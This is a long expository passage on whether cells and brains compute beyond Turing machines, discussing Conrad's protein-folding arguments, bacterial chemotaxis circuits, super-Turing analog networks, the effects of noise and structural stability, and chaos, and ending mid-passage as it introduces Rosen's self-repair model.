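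Bryant also wrote a computer simulation in which such rules found the one route through a network of seven points that visits each point once. For living cells she had only estimates, which gave a human cell at least 80 megabytes of writable chromatin and probably hundreds of different complexes. Her two estimates of speed, 10,000 and a million operations a second, are higher than her own assumptions allow. The first assumes 20,000 enzymes that each cover 50 letters a second. With a nucleosome every 200 letters, each enzyme passes one every four seconds, which makes 5,000 operations a second in total. The second assumes one operation a second on one percent of ten million nucleosomes, which makes 100,000. The corrected speeds are still enough for a cell that has hours to compute, so the errors don't weaken her argument.

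The limited length of a chromosome is no great objection either. Bryant's rules never refer to the length of the tape, so imagining a longer one is as fair as imagining a laptop with more memory. It is more doubtful whether cells contain the right rules. The behaviour that biologists have documented is mostly simpler, such as a mark that spreads from one nucleosome to the next until it reaches a barrier, and a finite automaton could control that. Some biologists dispute that the marks carry much information beyond what one could work out from the proteins bound to the DNA. Bryant acknowledges that real chromatin may only translate patterns of marks directly into effects. To settle the question, someone would have to observe a cell writing marks that it later reads to determine what to write next, over a stretch that grows with the size of the problem.

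## Conrad's case that folding proteins compute as programs cannot, from 1972

People who look for a Turing machine inside the cell look for a tape and for enzymes that act as its rule table. Michael Conrad, a theorist who spent much of his career in the computer science department at Wayne State University, thought the tape was the least interesting part. From 1972 he argued that the most important processing in a cell happens when a protein folds and when its shape fits another molecule's, and that nobody can write this processing as a program.

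Conrad's claim is about organisation and efficiency. Readers often take it as a claim about scope, partly because of how he phrased it, but his own papers concede that point. His argument about efficiency is partly right.

### Folding in place of instructions

Conrad's *The importance of molecular hierarchy in information processing* (1972) starts with two conditions that let an engineer turn a Turing machine's table into a working device. Each part must do one definite thing, and the engineer must be able to work out what the whole will do from the parts and their connections. The nets of McCulloch and Pitts satisfy both conditions. Von Neumann's self-copying machine does too, but only because he ruled out any spontaneous behavior in its components.

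Conrad argued that cells do not satisfy the second condition. A ribosome reads a gene one triplet at a time, but the chain it produces then folds by itself, through physical forces acting among many amino acids at once. An enzyme's function depends on the resulting shape and distribution of electric charge. The gene lists neither the steps of folding nor the function of the finished enzyme. It describes only a chain of amino acids, so Conrad denied that DNA is a program.

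Heat then makes the folded protein collide with other molecules at random, from every angle, and a pair stays together where their shapes and charges match. The system settles towards lower free energy (roughly, the state that molecules at a steady temperature tend to end up in), as salt does when it crystallizes.

Conrad and his Detroit colleague Klaus-Peter Zauner (1996), in *Molecular Computing*, described an imaginary cell that uses this to recognise patterns. Signals reach the cell along several lines, and each active line releases a protein with its own shape. The proteins fit together like jigsaw pieces, so different sets of active lines produce different clusters. Enzymes inside the cell that recognise some feature of a cluster trigger the response.

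Suppose there are three lines, A, B and C, and an enzyme fits a groove that forms only where A's protein lies against C's. The cell responds when A and C are active. If B's protein happens to wedge itself between the other two, the cell does not respond when all three are active. The cell follows the rule "A and C but not B", although nobody wrote that rule anywhere, and changing the rule requires changing the shape of a molecule.

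Conrad argued that this is not analog computing either. The builder of an analog computer chooses and connects components so that they obey the equation to be solved, but nobody can choose a protein's parts that way. The only way to "program" a protein is to vary it and keep the variants that work.

### Enzymes that read several signals

Real enzymes do combine signals. The standard example in *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells* (Bray, 1995) is aspartate transcarbamoylase, which starts the synthesis of some of the building blocks of RNA and DNA. Its two raw materials push it into an active shape, and CTP, one of the pathway's end products, pushes it into an inactive one. The enzyme switches abruptly between the two because it has several subunits that change shape together. Its speed therefore depends on three concentrations, and it slows down when the cell already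 has enough CTP.

Bray, a zoologist at Cambridge, represented such proteins as the simple units of an artificial neural network, which add up weighted inputs and respond more strongly as the total rises. A protein with two places for phosphate groups acts somewhat like an AND gate if it works only when both are filled, and like an OR gate if filling either one is enough.

His best worked case is how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. The cell swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a new random direction. It makes progress because it tumbles less often when conditions are improving. The circuit works like this:

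- Receptors on the surface bind food molecules. Inside the cell, a protein called CheA sits against the receptors, takes on phosphate groups and passes them to a smaller protein, CheY.
- CheY carrying a phosphate drifts to the motor that turns the cell's propellers and makes the cell tumble. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so the message soon lapses.
- When a receptor binds food, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY reaches the motor with a phosphate, and the cell keeps swimming. All this takes less than a tenth of a second.
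- Over several seconds, the enzyme CheR attaches up to four methyl groups to each receptor, which make CheA more active again. CheB removes them, but it works well only when CheA has given it a phosphate. While CheA is quiet, methyl groups therefore build up until its activity returns to normal.

A toy model with invented numbers shows what the slow part is for. Suppose CheA's activity is 10, minus the food level, plus the methylation level, and that each second methylation changes by half the difference between 10 and the current activity. If the food level jumps from 0 to 4 and stays there, activity drops to 6 and then recovers to 8, 9 and 9.5, so the bacterium stops responding to a constant food level. If food instead rises by 1 every second, activity settles at 8, and if it rises by 2 every second, at 6. The drop below 10 is proportional to how fast food is increasing, which is what a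 swimming cell needs to detect.

The methyl groups are a memory of the last few seconds. This memory can't grow, because a cell has a limited number of receptors, each with four places for methyl groups, so the circuit can compute no more than a finite automaton can. But it is organised very differently from a laptop. Instead of wires, it has molecules that drift through the cell and bump into other molecules.

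Bray limited the comparison to pathways whose main job is to pass on and process information. Many proteins build structures, make molecules or produce movement, and he thought it inappropriate to call these computational devices even when other molecules regulate them. This restriction is close to the mechanistic account of computation. The food-seeking circuit does compute on that account, so the claim that cells do not compute at all fails there too.

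### Is one protein more than a switch?

Bray and Conrad disagreed about how much one protein can do. Bray thought the simple unit of an artificial network described a protein better than it describes a neuron, because neurons are more complicated. Conrad thought such models leave out most of what an enzyme does with its shape.

Conrad and Zauner (2003), in *Conformation-Based Computing*, tested this in the laboratory with XOR, which is true when exactly one of two signals is present. No single unit that adds weighted signals and compares the total with a threshold can compute XOR. Each signal alone would have to push the total over the threshold, so both together would push it further over, but XOR requires the total to stay below the threshold when both are present.

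They used malate dehydrogenase, an enzyme from pig heart. Each input was a squirt of solution, with magnesium chloride for a 1 and without it for a 0. They mixed two squirts, added the enzyme, waited ten seconds and measured how much ultraviolet light the mixture absorbed. One dose of magnesium gave a stronger reading than none or two. They ran 135 inputs in a row, and a single cut-off classified every one correctly.

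So one enzyme can do something that one threshold unit cannot, but the advantage is small. Both inputs were magnesium, so the enzyme did not have to distinguish them. It responded to the total amount, and its response peaked at an intermediate level. Three McCulloch-Pitts neurons can do the same job, with one firing for P without Q, another for Q without P, and the third if either of those fired. Conrad and Zauner called the device extremely modest and said that choosing XOR had ruled out finding anything beyond the practical reach of a program.

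### The table that nobody can write down

Their case that proteins can go further begins by counting the bits needed to specify what a device does. If a device receives n yes-or-no signals and returns m of them, a table with one row for each possible input describes its entire behaviour. The table has 2^n rows of m bits each, so telling a machine which possible table you want takes m × 2^n bits.

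With three inputs and one output, the table has 8 rows, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible tables. If programs can be only 4 bits long, there are 16 programs, and they can produce at most 16 of the 256 tables, or 1/16. In general, programs of b bits can reach at most a fraction 2^(b − m2^n) of the tables. (Allowing shorter programs as well would nearly double the fraction, which hardly matters.)

The fraction soon becomes tiny. Suppose a machine has to sort black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels into those with some feature and those without it. Now n is 100, and the table has about 1.3 × 10^30 rows. An arbitrary sorting of the images could need a program of about 10^20 gigabytes. A faster machine with more memory would not help, because the difficulty is in telling it what to do. Some sortings are easy, such as testing whether an image is all black, which takes one line because every row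 of the table but one has the same output. Conrad and Zauner concluded that so-called general-purpose computers are specialized for tables with short descriptions.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to proteins. There are 20^300, or about 2^1,297, possible chains of 300 amino acids, so in fixed surroundings they can have at most that many behaviours. With 11 yes-or-no signals and one output, the table of outputs already has 2,048 bits, so proteins of that length can produce at most one in 2^751 of the possible tables. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits. Even adding the 2.8 × 10^20 bits that von Neumann thought a brain might take in over a lifetime leaves the total far short of the 1.3 × 10^30 bits needed to specify an arbitrary sorting of 10 by 10 images. People therefore can't learn such a sorting, just as programmers can't write one.

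Conrad and Zauner partly conceded this in 2003, when they wrote that the number of functions an evolved system can implement "may not be larger than that in programmable systems", because evolution has limited time. They had been blunter in *DNA as a vehicle for the self-assembly model of computing* (1998), where they called the problem of adapting a recogniser to arbitrary groupings "intractable for any known model of computation".

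They kept a narrower claim, that the tables evolved systems do reach are more complex, meaning that the shortest program for them is longer. This claim is weak too. What a protein does depends on its sequence, its surroundings and the laws of physics. The laws are the same for every protein, and a simulator of them might take a few megabytes. Adding the sequence and the surroundings to the simulator gives a fairly short program that generates the protein's table, provided a Turing machine can simulate folding at all. In 1972 Conrad accepted that a Turing program may generate a biological system's behaviour, though he denied that the system follows the program.

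Conrad and Zauner also pointed to the random motion of heat, which has no short description. But a recogniser is useful only if it always gives the same answer to the same pattern, so although the randomness helps the molecules search, it must not change the answer.

Conrad's case then has to rest on running time and hardware. A simulator can be short and still take longer to run than anyone can wait, while the protein folds in a fraction of a second. So the counting argument about program length gives the case the least support, although it looks like the strongest part.

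### What a user's manual costs

Conrad's more general argument is his tradeoff principle, which holds that a system cannot be highly programmable, highly efficient and highly evolvable at the same time. In 1988 he called a real system programmable if it has a finite user's manual in which someone can look up what each part will do.

Efficiency suffers because the machine can use only a small share of its possible interactions. A system of n particles has up to n² of them. For the manual to stay accurate as the machine grows, adding a part must not change how the others behave. Each part can then have only a fixed number of inputs, C, so the machine can use only Cn interactions. With 1,000 parts and three inputs each, it uses 3,000 of a million possible interactions, or 0.3 percent. With a million parts, it uses 0.0003 percent. A serial machine, with only K parts active at a time, uses an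 even smaller share, K/n².

This describes chip design well, since designers work hard to stop neighbouring wires from affecting each other. It is a much weaker measure of lost computing power, because n² counts all possible interactions, whether or not they are useful. An amino acid in a folded protein touches only a handful of others, so the strong interactions in a protein also grow roughly in proportion to its length. A human brain, with roughly 10^11 neurons and perhaps 10^15 synapses, uses only about one in ten million of the possible pairs of neurons. Conrad would answer that the missing interactions are inside the neurons' proteins, but counting interactions can't settle how much those add.

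A short program evolves less easily because it controls a large table, so a small change to the program alters many entries at once. The seven-state automaton that finds remainders on division by 7 uses the rule 10r + d. Changing the 10 to 11 makes it give the wrong remainder for 80 of the 90 two-digit numbers. In a protein, most changes of a single amino acid alter the shape slightly, and extra amino acids can absorb the effect, so natural selection can improve an enzyme in small steps that each leave it working. Conrad noted in 1972 that this tolerance can itself evolve, since larger enzymes with more redundant bonds are less affected by a typical mutation.

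This part of the argument is persuasive about programs that people write by hand but much weaker about computers, because a programmable machine can simulate something evolvable, and small changes to the simulated system can then have small effects. Conrad and Zauner accepted this and objected only that the simulation takes extra computation. Conrad's group had itself built a simulated network of evolvable neurons that ran on an ordinary computer and learned to navigate mazes, recognise Chinese characters and diagnose hepatitis.

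### Paying for the simulation

Conrad conjectured in 1972 that a programmable machine cannot simulate such a system without distorting its speed or the amount of hardware it uses. *The brain-machine disanalogy* (1989) extends this conjecture to minds, claiming that programmable machines simulating evolvable ones are too wasteful to support cognitive abilities comparable to those of organisms. Even there, he called them inefficient rather than incapable.

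The computer scientists Hu and Zeigler (2002) re-examined these claims in *The brain-machine disanalogy revisited*, a tribute to Conrad. Within the classical theory of computation, they found no way to confirm that programmability places a fundamental limit on computing power, but they agreed that the parts that make a machine programmable leave fewer resources for the problem itself. For systems that must respond to a user in real time, they found that some of Conrad's contrasts held up, such as the difficulty symbol-manipulating programs have with perception. They also found cases in which biological hardware limits what brains can do.

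In 2003 Conrad and Zauner wrote that no existing program could tell whether an object in front of it was a chair, because chairs vary too much, though people do it easily. Neural networks have now done this for more than a decade, and 100 megabytes is plenty for one. So the table for "chair" does have a short description, and people had only lacked a way to find it. This partly supports Conrad, because nobody writes the rules in such a network. Training adjusts millions of numbers by small amounts until the answers improve, which is much closer to his picture of evolution than to a programmer at work. He and Zauner had already classed trained networks as adaptable and not effectively programmable. But they expected that anyone who gave up programmability would want molecular components too, and these networks run on ordinary programmable chips. Neural networks can also hold conversations,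 which is hard to reconcile with the 1989 conclusion.

Their other example was whether a protein with a given amino acid sequence dissolves in water above some threshold. They said that calculating the answer from physics was hopeless, but that a machine could make the protein and measure it, "in effect performing a computation". However, one condition for usable computing is that the user can state the rule without referring to the device, since otherwise every experiment would be a computation. This example fails that condition because the question is simply what the molecule does in water.

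Even special-purpose supercomputers that follow every atom simulate less than a thousandth of a second of one small protein's motion per day. Conrad's conjecture is most convincing here. But AlphaFold, a neural network that DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts the final shape of most proteins from their sequences, often in minutes, without simulating the motion. Conrad had distinguished these two tasks in 1972, and he called matching a system's inputs and outputs a looser notion of simulation. The looser task has turned out to take far less computation. AlphaFold is worse at predicting how a shape shifts with its surroundings, which is the part Conrad cared about most.

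Proteins are more likely to have an advantage in energy use. Conrad and Zauner estimated that a typical biochemical reaction uses 10 to 100 kT, in line with the copying enzymes that Bennett studied, and that a nerve impulse uses 100,000 to 10 billion kT. A cell that uses proteins for recognition and sends an impulse only at the end would therefore save a great deal of energy. But they went too far in claiming that the recognition itself uses no energy. Binding driven by heat alone can reverse just as easily, and *E. coli* uses up a phosphate group each time it passes on a message that has to last.

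### Protein computers since 2024

In *On design principles for a molecular computer* (1985), Conrad proposed that engineers adapt enzymes for tasks such as pattern recognition. Two groups have recently done something similar, in opposite ways.

Ghosh, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *A recursive enzymatic competition network capable of multitask molecular information processing*, used a method close to Conrad's. They fixed seven enzymes to beads in a tiny tank and fed in seven short protein fragments. The enzymes competed to cut the fragments and the resulting pieces. When all the fragments went in together, the output differed from the sum of what each produced alone, an effect Conrad and Zauner had predicted from a computer simulation of two invented enzymes. Ghosh and colleagues recorded 103 signals from the pieces and trained a simple weighted sum of them to give the answer. The mixture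 could compute XOR on two inputs, pick out a circular or an hourglass-shaped region of the input range, and measure temperature to within about 1.3 °C. Versions with three or five enzymes could not do the classification tasks.

The best support for Conrad here is that nobody designed the reactions one by one. The comparison with digital computers supports him less, because standard learning programs did about as well on the same small problems, while the enzymes took an hour to settle for each input and a computer had to find the weights. Folded proteins don't seem to be essential either. Baltussen, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Chemical reservoir computation in a self-organizing reaction network*, had already done similar tasks with the formose reaction, a network of sugar-forming reactions that uses no enzymes. Ghosh and colleagues rate that system as a better computer than the enzyme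 one.

By contrast, Chen, Linton and colleagues (2024), in *A synthetic protein-level neural network in mammalian cells*, designed proteins that pair only with chosen partners and attached them to halves of viral enzymes that cut particular sequences. In human kidney cells, the circuit compared the amounts of two input proteins. The more plentiful input assembled its own cutting enzyme, which protected its own side and disabled the other. When the circuit was linked to a protein that triggers cell death, the comparison determined whether cells lived or died. In the simplest version, eight starting proteins gave rise to 158 kinds of molecule and 310 reactions.

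That looks like the kind of complexity Conrad had in mind, yet Chen and colleagues simulated all of it on a computer before building it, and the cells mostly behaved as the simulation predicted. They could do this because each part does nearly the same thing wherever they put it, so their proteins come with something like a user's manual. Conrad would say they had given up most of what proteins can do, as he said of early DNA computers. He may be right, but engineers keep getting circuits to work this way. Li and Elowitz still describe cutting and pasting protein domains as a powerful way to build new devices in the status report *Protein engineering* (2026).

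Neither group gave its proteins a problem that is hard for a digital computer. A fair test of Conrad's conjecture would use such a problem and count the time and energy that both the proteins and the computer needed, including for training.

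## Analog networks, precision and noise, from 1990

Conrad's argument was mostly about efficiency. Continuous signals raise the question of which problems can be solved at all, because a voltage or a concentration can in principle take infinitely many values, while a Turing machine has a finite list of symbols. Mathematicians have proved that networks of continuous units can solve problems no Turing machine can solve, and also that such networks can't even check whether brackets are balanced. These results don't conflict, because they assume different levels of precision.

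Turing wrote in 1950 that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", since a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He argued that this does not rule out imitation by a digital computer, and gave the example of the differential analyser, an analog machine that solved equations with rotating shafts. If it were used to calculate pi, it would give a slightly different answer each time. A digital computer could not predict which answer, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Someone who saw only the answers would find it very hard to tell the machines apart.

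This reply works because the analyser is imprecise, so it does not apply to an analog machine with perfect precision. From 1990, mathematicians worked out what such a machine could do.

### A stack inside a number

A machine with one stack, a pile of notes it can read only from the top, can check whether brackets match, and a second stack lets it compute anything a Turing machine can. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the tape head and the other holds the rest, so the machine simulates moving the head by taking a symbol off one stack and putting it on the other. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that two continuous quantities can replace the two stacks, because the digits of a single number can hold a string of any length.

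Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, built this into a network. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, except that totals below 0 become 0 and totals above 1 become 1. Unlike a McCulloch-Pitts neuron, which outputs only 0 or 1, this unit can also output any value in between.

They write the stack as a fraction in base 4, with the top symbol first, using the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath it is therefore 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. If q is the number, the network handles the stack like this:

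- To read the top symbol, it computes 4q − 2 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. For 13/16 this gives 5/4, which becomes 1, the correct symbol.
- To remove a 1 from the top, it computes 4q − 3, which gives 1/4. That is the code for a stack holding a single 0. (To remove a 0, it computes 4q − 1.)
- To put a 1 on top, it computes q/4 + 3/4, which turns 1/4 back into 13/16. To put a 0 on top, it adds 1/4 instead of 3/4.
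- An empty stack is 0, and 4q cut off at 1 is 0 only if the stack is empty.

The base 4 encoding places every stack with 0 on top between 1/4 and 1/2, and every stack with 1 on top between 3/4 and 1. Because of this gap, the network never has to separate two almost equal numbers to read the top digit. In ordinary binary, 0.0111111 and 0.1000000 have different first digits but differ by only 1/128.

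The network also has to remove a symbol from the stack at some steps and leave the stack unchanged at others. An earlier design did this by multiplying signals, and its designer guessed that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag used inhibition instead. One unit calculates the shortened stack and another the unchanged stack, and a control signal pushes one unit's total below zero, so that unit outputs nothing. The rule table is an ordinary net of logic gates, as in 1943. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, and the network needs about four steps for each step of the Turing machine.

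The result holds when all the weights are rational numbers, meaning fractions such as 3/4. A Turing machine can do exact arithmetic with fractions, so it can simulate such a network in turn. The two can therefore compute the same functions.

### Answers stored in a constant

If the weights can be any real numbers, the network can compute more than a Turing machine can. No Turing machine can determine in general which machines print for ever, but there is a real number between 0 and 1 whose nth base-4 digit is 3 if machine n prints for ever and 1 if it does not. If this number is a weight in the network, the network can determine whether machine 500 prints for ever by loading the weight as a stack, removing 499 symbols and reading the next.

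The same method lets a network with the right weights answer any yes-or-no question about strings, given enough time. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the network may have to remove exponentially many digits to reach the one it needs. Siegelmann and others call such networks "super-Turing".

The logician Martin Davis objected in 2004 that these networks produce uncomputable results only because someone has put an uncomputable number into them. The network looks up the answer in a constant that already contains it, and a Turing machine with the same constant on a second tape could do the same. Later work on these networks agrees about the mechanism. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) matches the real weights exactly with "advice", the term in complexity theory for extra information that a Turing machine is given without having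 to compute it.

Nature could logically contain such a constant without anybody having put it there, but physicists have measured hardly any constant to more than about a dozen digits, and a synapse is far less exact than a laboratory standard. Anyone who found the constant could not know that its later digits were correct without solving the problem by other means. Mathematicians have also embedded super-Turing systems in the equations of ideal fluids, but *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (2025) describes these abstract systems as not physically realisable, even in principle.

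### What one percent of noise does

Rational weights avoid Davis's objection, but they still require exact arithmetic. Suppose a network has stored the symbols 1, 0, 1, 1, with the first on top, as the value 0.871, and a single disturbance lowers that value by 0.01 before the network reads the symbols off one by one.

| Symbols removed | Exact value | Correct top symbol | Disturbed value | Symbol read |
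|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.871 | 1 | 0.861 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.484 | 0 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 1 | 0.778 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.110 | 0 |

Removing a symbol multiplies both the number and its error by 4, so an error of 0.01 grows to 0.04, 0.16 and then 0.64, and the network gets the fourth symbol wrong. A better code would help only a little, because with errors of up to 0.01 either way, the range from 0 to 1 holds about 50 distinguishable values, or between five and six bits.

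A stack of 1,000 symbols would need an error below about one part in 10^602, and nerve signals have nothing like that precision. Physical quantities also come in lumps, since ions carry a neuron's charge and molecules make up a concentration. A quantity made of every atom in the observable universe, roughly 10^80 of them, would have enough levels for about 130 base-4 digits. (Some chemical models store a number as an exact count of molecules, which avoids the digits but needs a test tube that can hold ever more molecules.)

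Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, modelled an analog system in which a random disturbance moves the state after every step. The system must still answer correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. They proved that such a system can recognise only what a finite automaton can, even with arbitrarily small noise, unlimited time and any real-valued weights. The result also covers networks of spiking neurons, where the state is the list of times at which each neuron fired during the last 30 milliseconds or so.

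Roughly, the argument is that noise makes an input string lead to a probability distribution over possible states instead of one definite state. If two strings lead to nearly the same distribution, the system must treat them alike whatever input follows, or its error rate would be too high. Because the noise smooths every distribution and the space of states is bounded, only finitely many distributions can differ enough from one another to matter. Each group of similar distributions then serves as one state of a finite automaton.

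The smoothing is essential. Maass and Orponen point out that an earlier proof for a special case assumed that a bounded space can hold only finitely many separate regions. Such a space can hold infinitely many if they keep shrinking, like the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Noise of a fixed size rules this out because it blurs together all the regions smaller than itself.

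Noise does more damage when it can occasionally be very large. Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, is usually small but has some chance of moving the state almost anywhere. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a network with feedback loops and this kind of noise cannot reliably tell whether a long string began with 0, which a finite automaton does easily. At every step there is at least a small chance, c, that the noise puts the system in a state unrelated to its past. If c is 1 percent and the network has to be right three times in four, then after 69 steps nothing earlier can affect its answer, since 0.99^69 is just under one half. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, which Siegelmann later co-wrote, extends these limits to a much wider class of noisy machines.

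So continuous signals don't make a noisy brain more powerful than a Turing machine. The theorems that limit such a brain also apply to a laptop, where heat or a stray particle can flip any bit, so over a long enough time the laptop loses the first symbol too. The two differ in the size of c. A digital circuit pushes every voltage back towards one of two levels at each step, before errors can build up. The number that holds a stack has no such levels, because every value in its range may stand for a different string.

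Networks whose units take continuous values can learn to store discrete states, much like a digital computer, when they are trained with noise and without being designed to do so. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes small networks trained with added noise to recognise simple patterns that a finite automaton can recognise. Their activity settled into separate clusters that withstood small disturbances, and each cluster corresponded to a state of an automaton. The experiment doesn't show how a network would handle tasks that need more than a finite automaton, such as matching nested brackets.

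### Errors in the equations

Noise disturbs the state of a system while it runs. A system can also differ slightly from the equations that describe it, because no synapse or enzyme has exactly the strength that the model gives it. A system is structurally stable if any small enough change in its equations leaves its behaviour essentially the same. A pendulum with friction is structurally stable, because slightly more or less friction still brings it to rest. A pendulum without friction is not, because it swings to the same height forever, and the slightest friction would bring it to rest.

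A stack stored as a number fails this test too. Suppose there is no noise, but the weight that should be 4 is 4.01. After the network removes the symbols 1, 0, 1, 1, the stack should be empty and the number should be 0. The number is instead 0.68, so the network keeps reading symbols that were never stored.

Moore (1998), in *Finite-Dimensional Analog Computers*, conjectured that no system with a fixed number of continuous variables can be universal if it is structurally stable, or typical in any other reasonable sense. This would not rule out chaos, since some chaotic systems are structurally stable.

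Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, proved a large part of this. They first defined what it means for a continuous system to simulate a Turing machine. The machine's tape and state must be translated into a position of the system, and the result translated back. If these translations can be arbitrarily complicated, they can do all the computing themselves, as with the warming rock that "printed" Turing's sequence, so the definition requires them to be simple. It also requires each situation of the Turing machine to correspond to a whole region of positions, and the system to carry each region into the right next one, so that a small error in the starting position does not change the result.

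A universal system exists under these rules. It is a smooth map that moves the points of a disk, with a small rectangle for each configuration of a universal Turing machine. The rectangles shrink by a factor of three for each extra digit on the tape, so the disk has room for all of them. The system tolerates errors, but only smaller and smaller ones as the tape fills up, with the limit approaching zero.

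They then ruled out two large classes of systems. The first contains systems that preserve areas or volumes, such as frictionless mechanical systems confined to a bounded region. Any universal machine can count 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each count needs its own region. If the map preserves area, the regions it produces from the first are all the same size, and infinitely many regions of equal size do not fit into a bounded space. The known universal maps that preserve area therefore work only for exact points and can't be made to tolerate errors in this way.

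The second class includes all the structurally stable systems. In such a system, every path eventually settles near one of a finite number of sets, each of which acts like a single memory bank. A universal machine can run in any number of separate loops. To simulate it, the system would need a separate region for each loop that it keeps returning to, and Cotler and Rezchikov showed that each such region must contain a whole memory bank. Because the system has only finitely many banks, it cannot simulate a universal machine.

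The structurally stable half of Moore's conjecture is now a theorem for smooth, reversible systems under this definition of simulation. The half about typical systems remains open. Structural stability is not typical once a system has enough dimensions, so the theorem does not cover many systems. Cotler and Rezchikov conjecture that typical smooth systems also fail to be universal, but they proved this only under strong extra conditions on how the system's positions encode the tape and on its running time.

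### A computer with one knob

The question about typical behaviour has an answer for one family of systems, the logistic maps. A logistic map takes a number x between 0 and 1 to ax(1 − x), where a is a fixed setting between 0 and 4. In *The Computational Capacity of the Logistic Family*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2026) start the map at 0.5 and write down 1 whenever the value is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With a = 3.5 the values run 0.875, 0.383, 0.827, 0.501 and then 0.875 again, so the output is 1011 repeated for ever. They treat the map as a computer whose input is a short string, and the answer is yes if the string ever appears in the output. At a = 3.5 the answer is yes for 101 and no for 00.

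Some settings of the knob make the map universal, meaning as powerful as any Turing machine. Rojas and Yampolsky proved that a setting chosen at random has probability zero of being one of these. At almost every other setting, an ordinary algorithm that can read the setting answers such questions in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. They also proved that every universal setting is chaotic. However, a large share of all settings are chaotic, and almost none of those are universal.

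Letting the algorithm read the setting guards against the problem Davis described. Earlier work had found uncomputable behaviour at many more settings, but there the setting could itself be an uncomputable number, and the uncomputability came from its digits. The newer result covers a single family with one variable, so it supports the conjecture about typical systems but does not prove it.

### Genes and neurons in the models

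Biologists usually describe a gene network with one equation for each gene product, and theorists often describe a neural circuit with one equation for each neuron. Both kinds of model have a fixed number of bounded variables, so these theorems apply to them. With realistic noise, they can compute no more than a finite automaton can. Without noise, they can be universal only if they are not structurally stable, and a system built from imprecise parts could hardly work without structural stability. In a gene network where levels are accurate to within about 10 percent, one concentration could hold only one symbol of the base-4 stack.

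Such a network may still have an enormous number of states. Twenty thousand genes that are each on or off have 2^20,000 combinations, which is plenty for a cell. But the network's description still sets a fixed limit on how much it can store. Akhlaghpour takes Moore's conjecture as a reason to look for memory in strings of RNA instead.

The theorems don't cover systems whose number of variables can grow. An idealised strand that gets longer might store as much as a Turing machine's tape, and so might an idealised sheet of tissue made of repeated copies of the same circuit, if a pattern of activity can spread into new areas. So the theorems count against the usual equations as models of a universal computer, but they leave open whether a cell or a brain contains one in some other form.

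### The argument from chaos

In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (September 2026), the science writer Roger Highfield reports work by Bruce Boghosian, Peter Coveney and Hongyan Wang on a simple chaotic rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a constant, keeps only the part after the decimal point and repeats. For some constants, notably even whole numbers, standard computer arithmetic produces entirely the wrong kind of behaviour. Highfield argues that if computers can't reproduce this rule's behaviour, we shouldn't assume they can reproduce a brain, which is full of feedback and chaos.

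The mathematical point is right, and it is easy to check when the constant is 2. Doubling a binary fraction and dropping the whole part deletes its first digit. In binary, 13/16 is 0.1101, and the rule takes it to 0.101, 0.01, 0.1 and then 0, where it stays. Standard single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so any starting value between one half and one reaches 0 within 24 steps. With 53 digits, it reaches 0 within 53 steps. With exact arithmetic, a typical real number never settles.

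However, a computer doesn't have to work with a fixed number of digits. To follow the doubling rule for 1,000 steps, it needs about 1,000 digits of the starting value. For the logistic map at almost any setting, Rojas and Yampolsky found that N steps require a little over 2N binary digits, which is a small number for any N that a simulation of a neuron would need. With enough digits, a computer can follow these rules for any finite stretch of time. Highfield's claim that more digits cannot cure the problem is true of a simulation that runs for ever with a fixed number of digits.

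An analog device, on the other hand, can't add digits. If noise disturbs its value by 1 percent, the uncertainty covers the whole range after seven doublings. From then on the device reads out random digits supplied by the noise, and its starting value is irrelevant. A computer can do the same by putting a random digit in the empty place at the end of the number after each doubling. The sequence then never dies out, and it has the same statistics as the exact rule started from a random point. Turing gave this answer about the differential analyser, and it applies to noisy chaotic systems generally. Cotler and Rezchikov note that uniform noise makes a continuous system almost indistinguishable from a machine that moves at random between finitely many states, and that most of the system's properties then become computable.

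Highfield could still say that no simulation will follow the particular path a brain takes, noise included, but the brain wouldn't repeat that path either, even if someone could put every neuron back exactly as it was. A mind that depended on the thirtieth binary digit of a membrane voltage would depend on a value that thermal noise constantly changes.

He also points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while AI relies on server farms that draw gigawatts. This is a claim about efficiency, and it compares one brain with buildings that serve millions of people. Tolerating errors does save energy, though, because a digital chip uses energy to keep every voltage close to one of two levels, and a system that can tolerate errors of 1 percent doesn't need to.

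## Arguments that organisms cannot be computed, from 1991

Some arguments that life goes beyond the Turing machine start from the facts that an organism makes its own working parts and keeps finding new uses for the things around it. These arguments do not depend on precision. In the strongest versions, the conclusion is that no Turing machine can simulate a system that does these things. If that is right, the bold physical version of the Church-Turing thesis is false, though that alone would not establish a difference of scope.

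### Rosen's loop

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen published his first models in 1958 and his fullest argument in *Life Itself* (1991). He began with the fact that every working part of a cell wears out. An enzyme that turns food into building material lasts for hours or days, and something has to replace it. Whatever replaces it also wears out and must be replaced in turn. Either this chain goes on forever or, as *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) explains, the whole network has to repair itself.

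Rosen wrote each job as a map, a rule that takes one thing to another. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives the maps as three equations:

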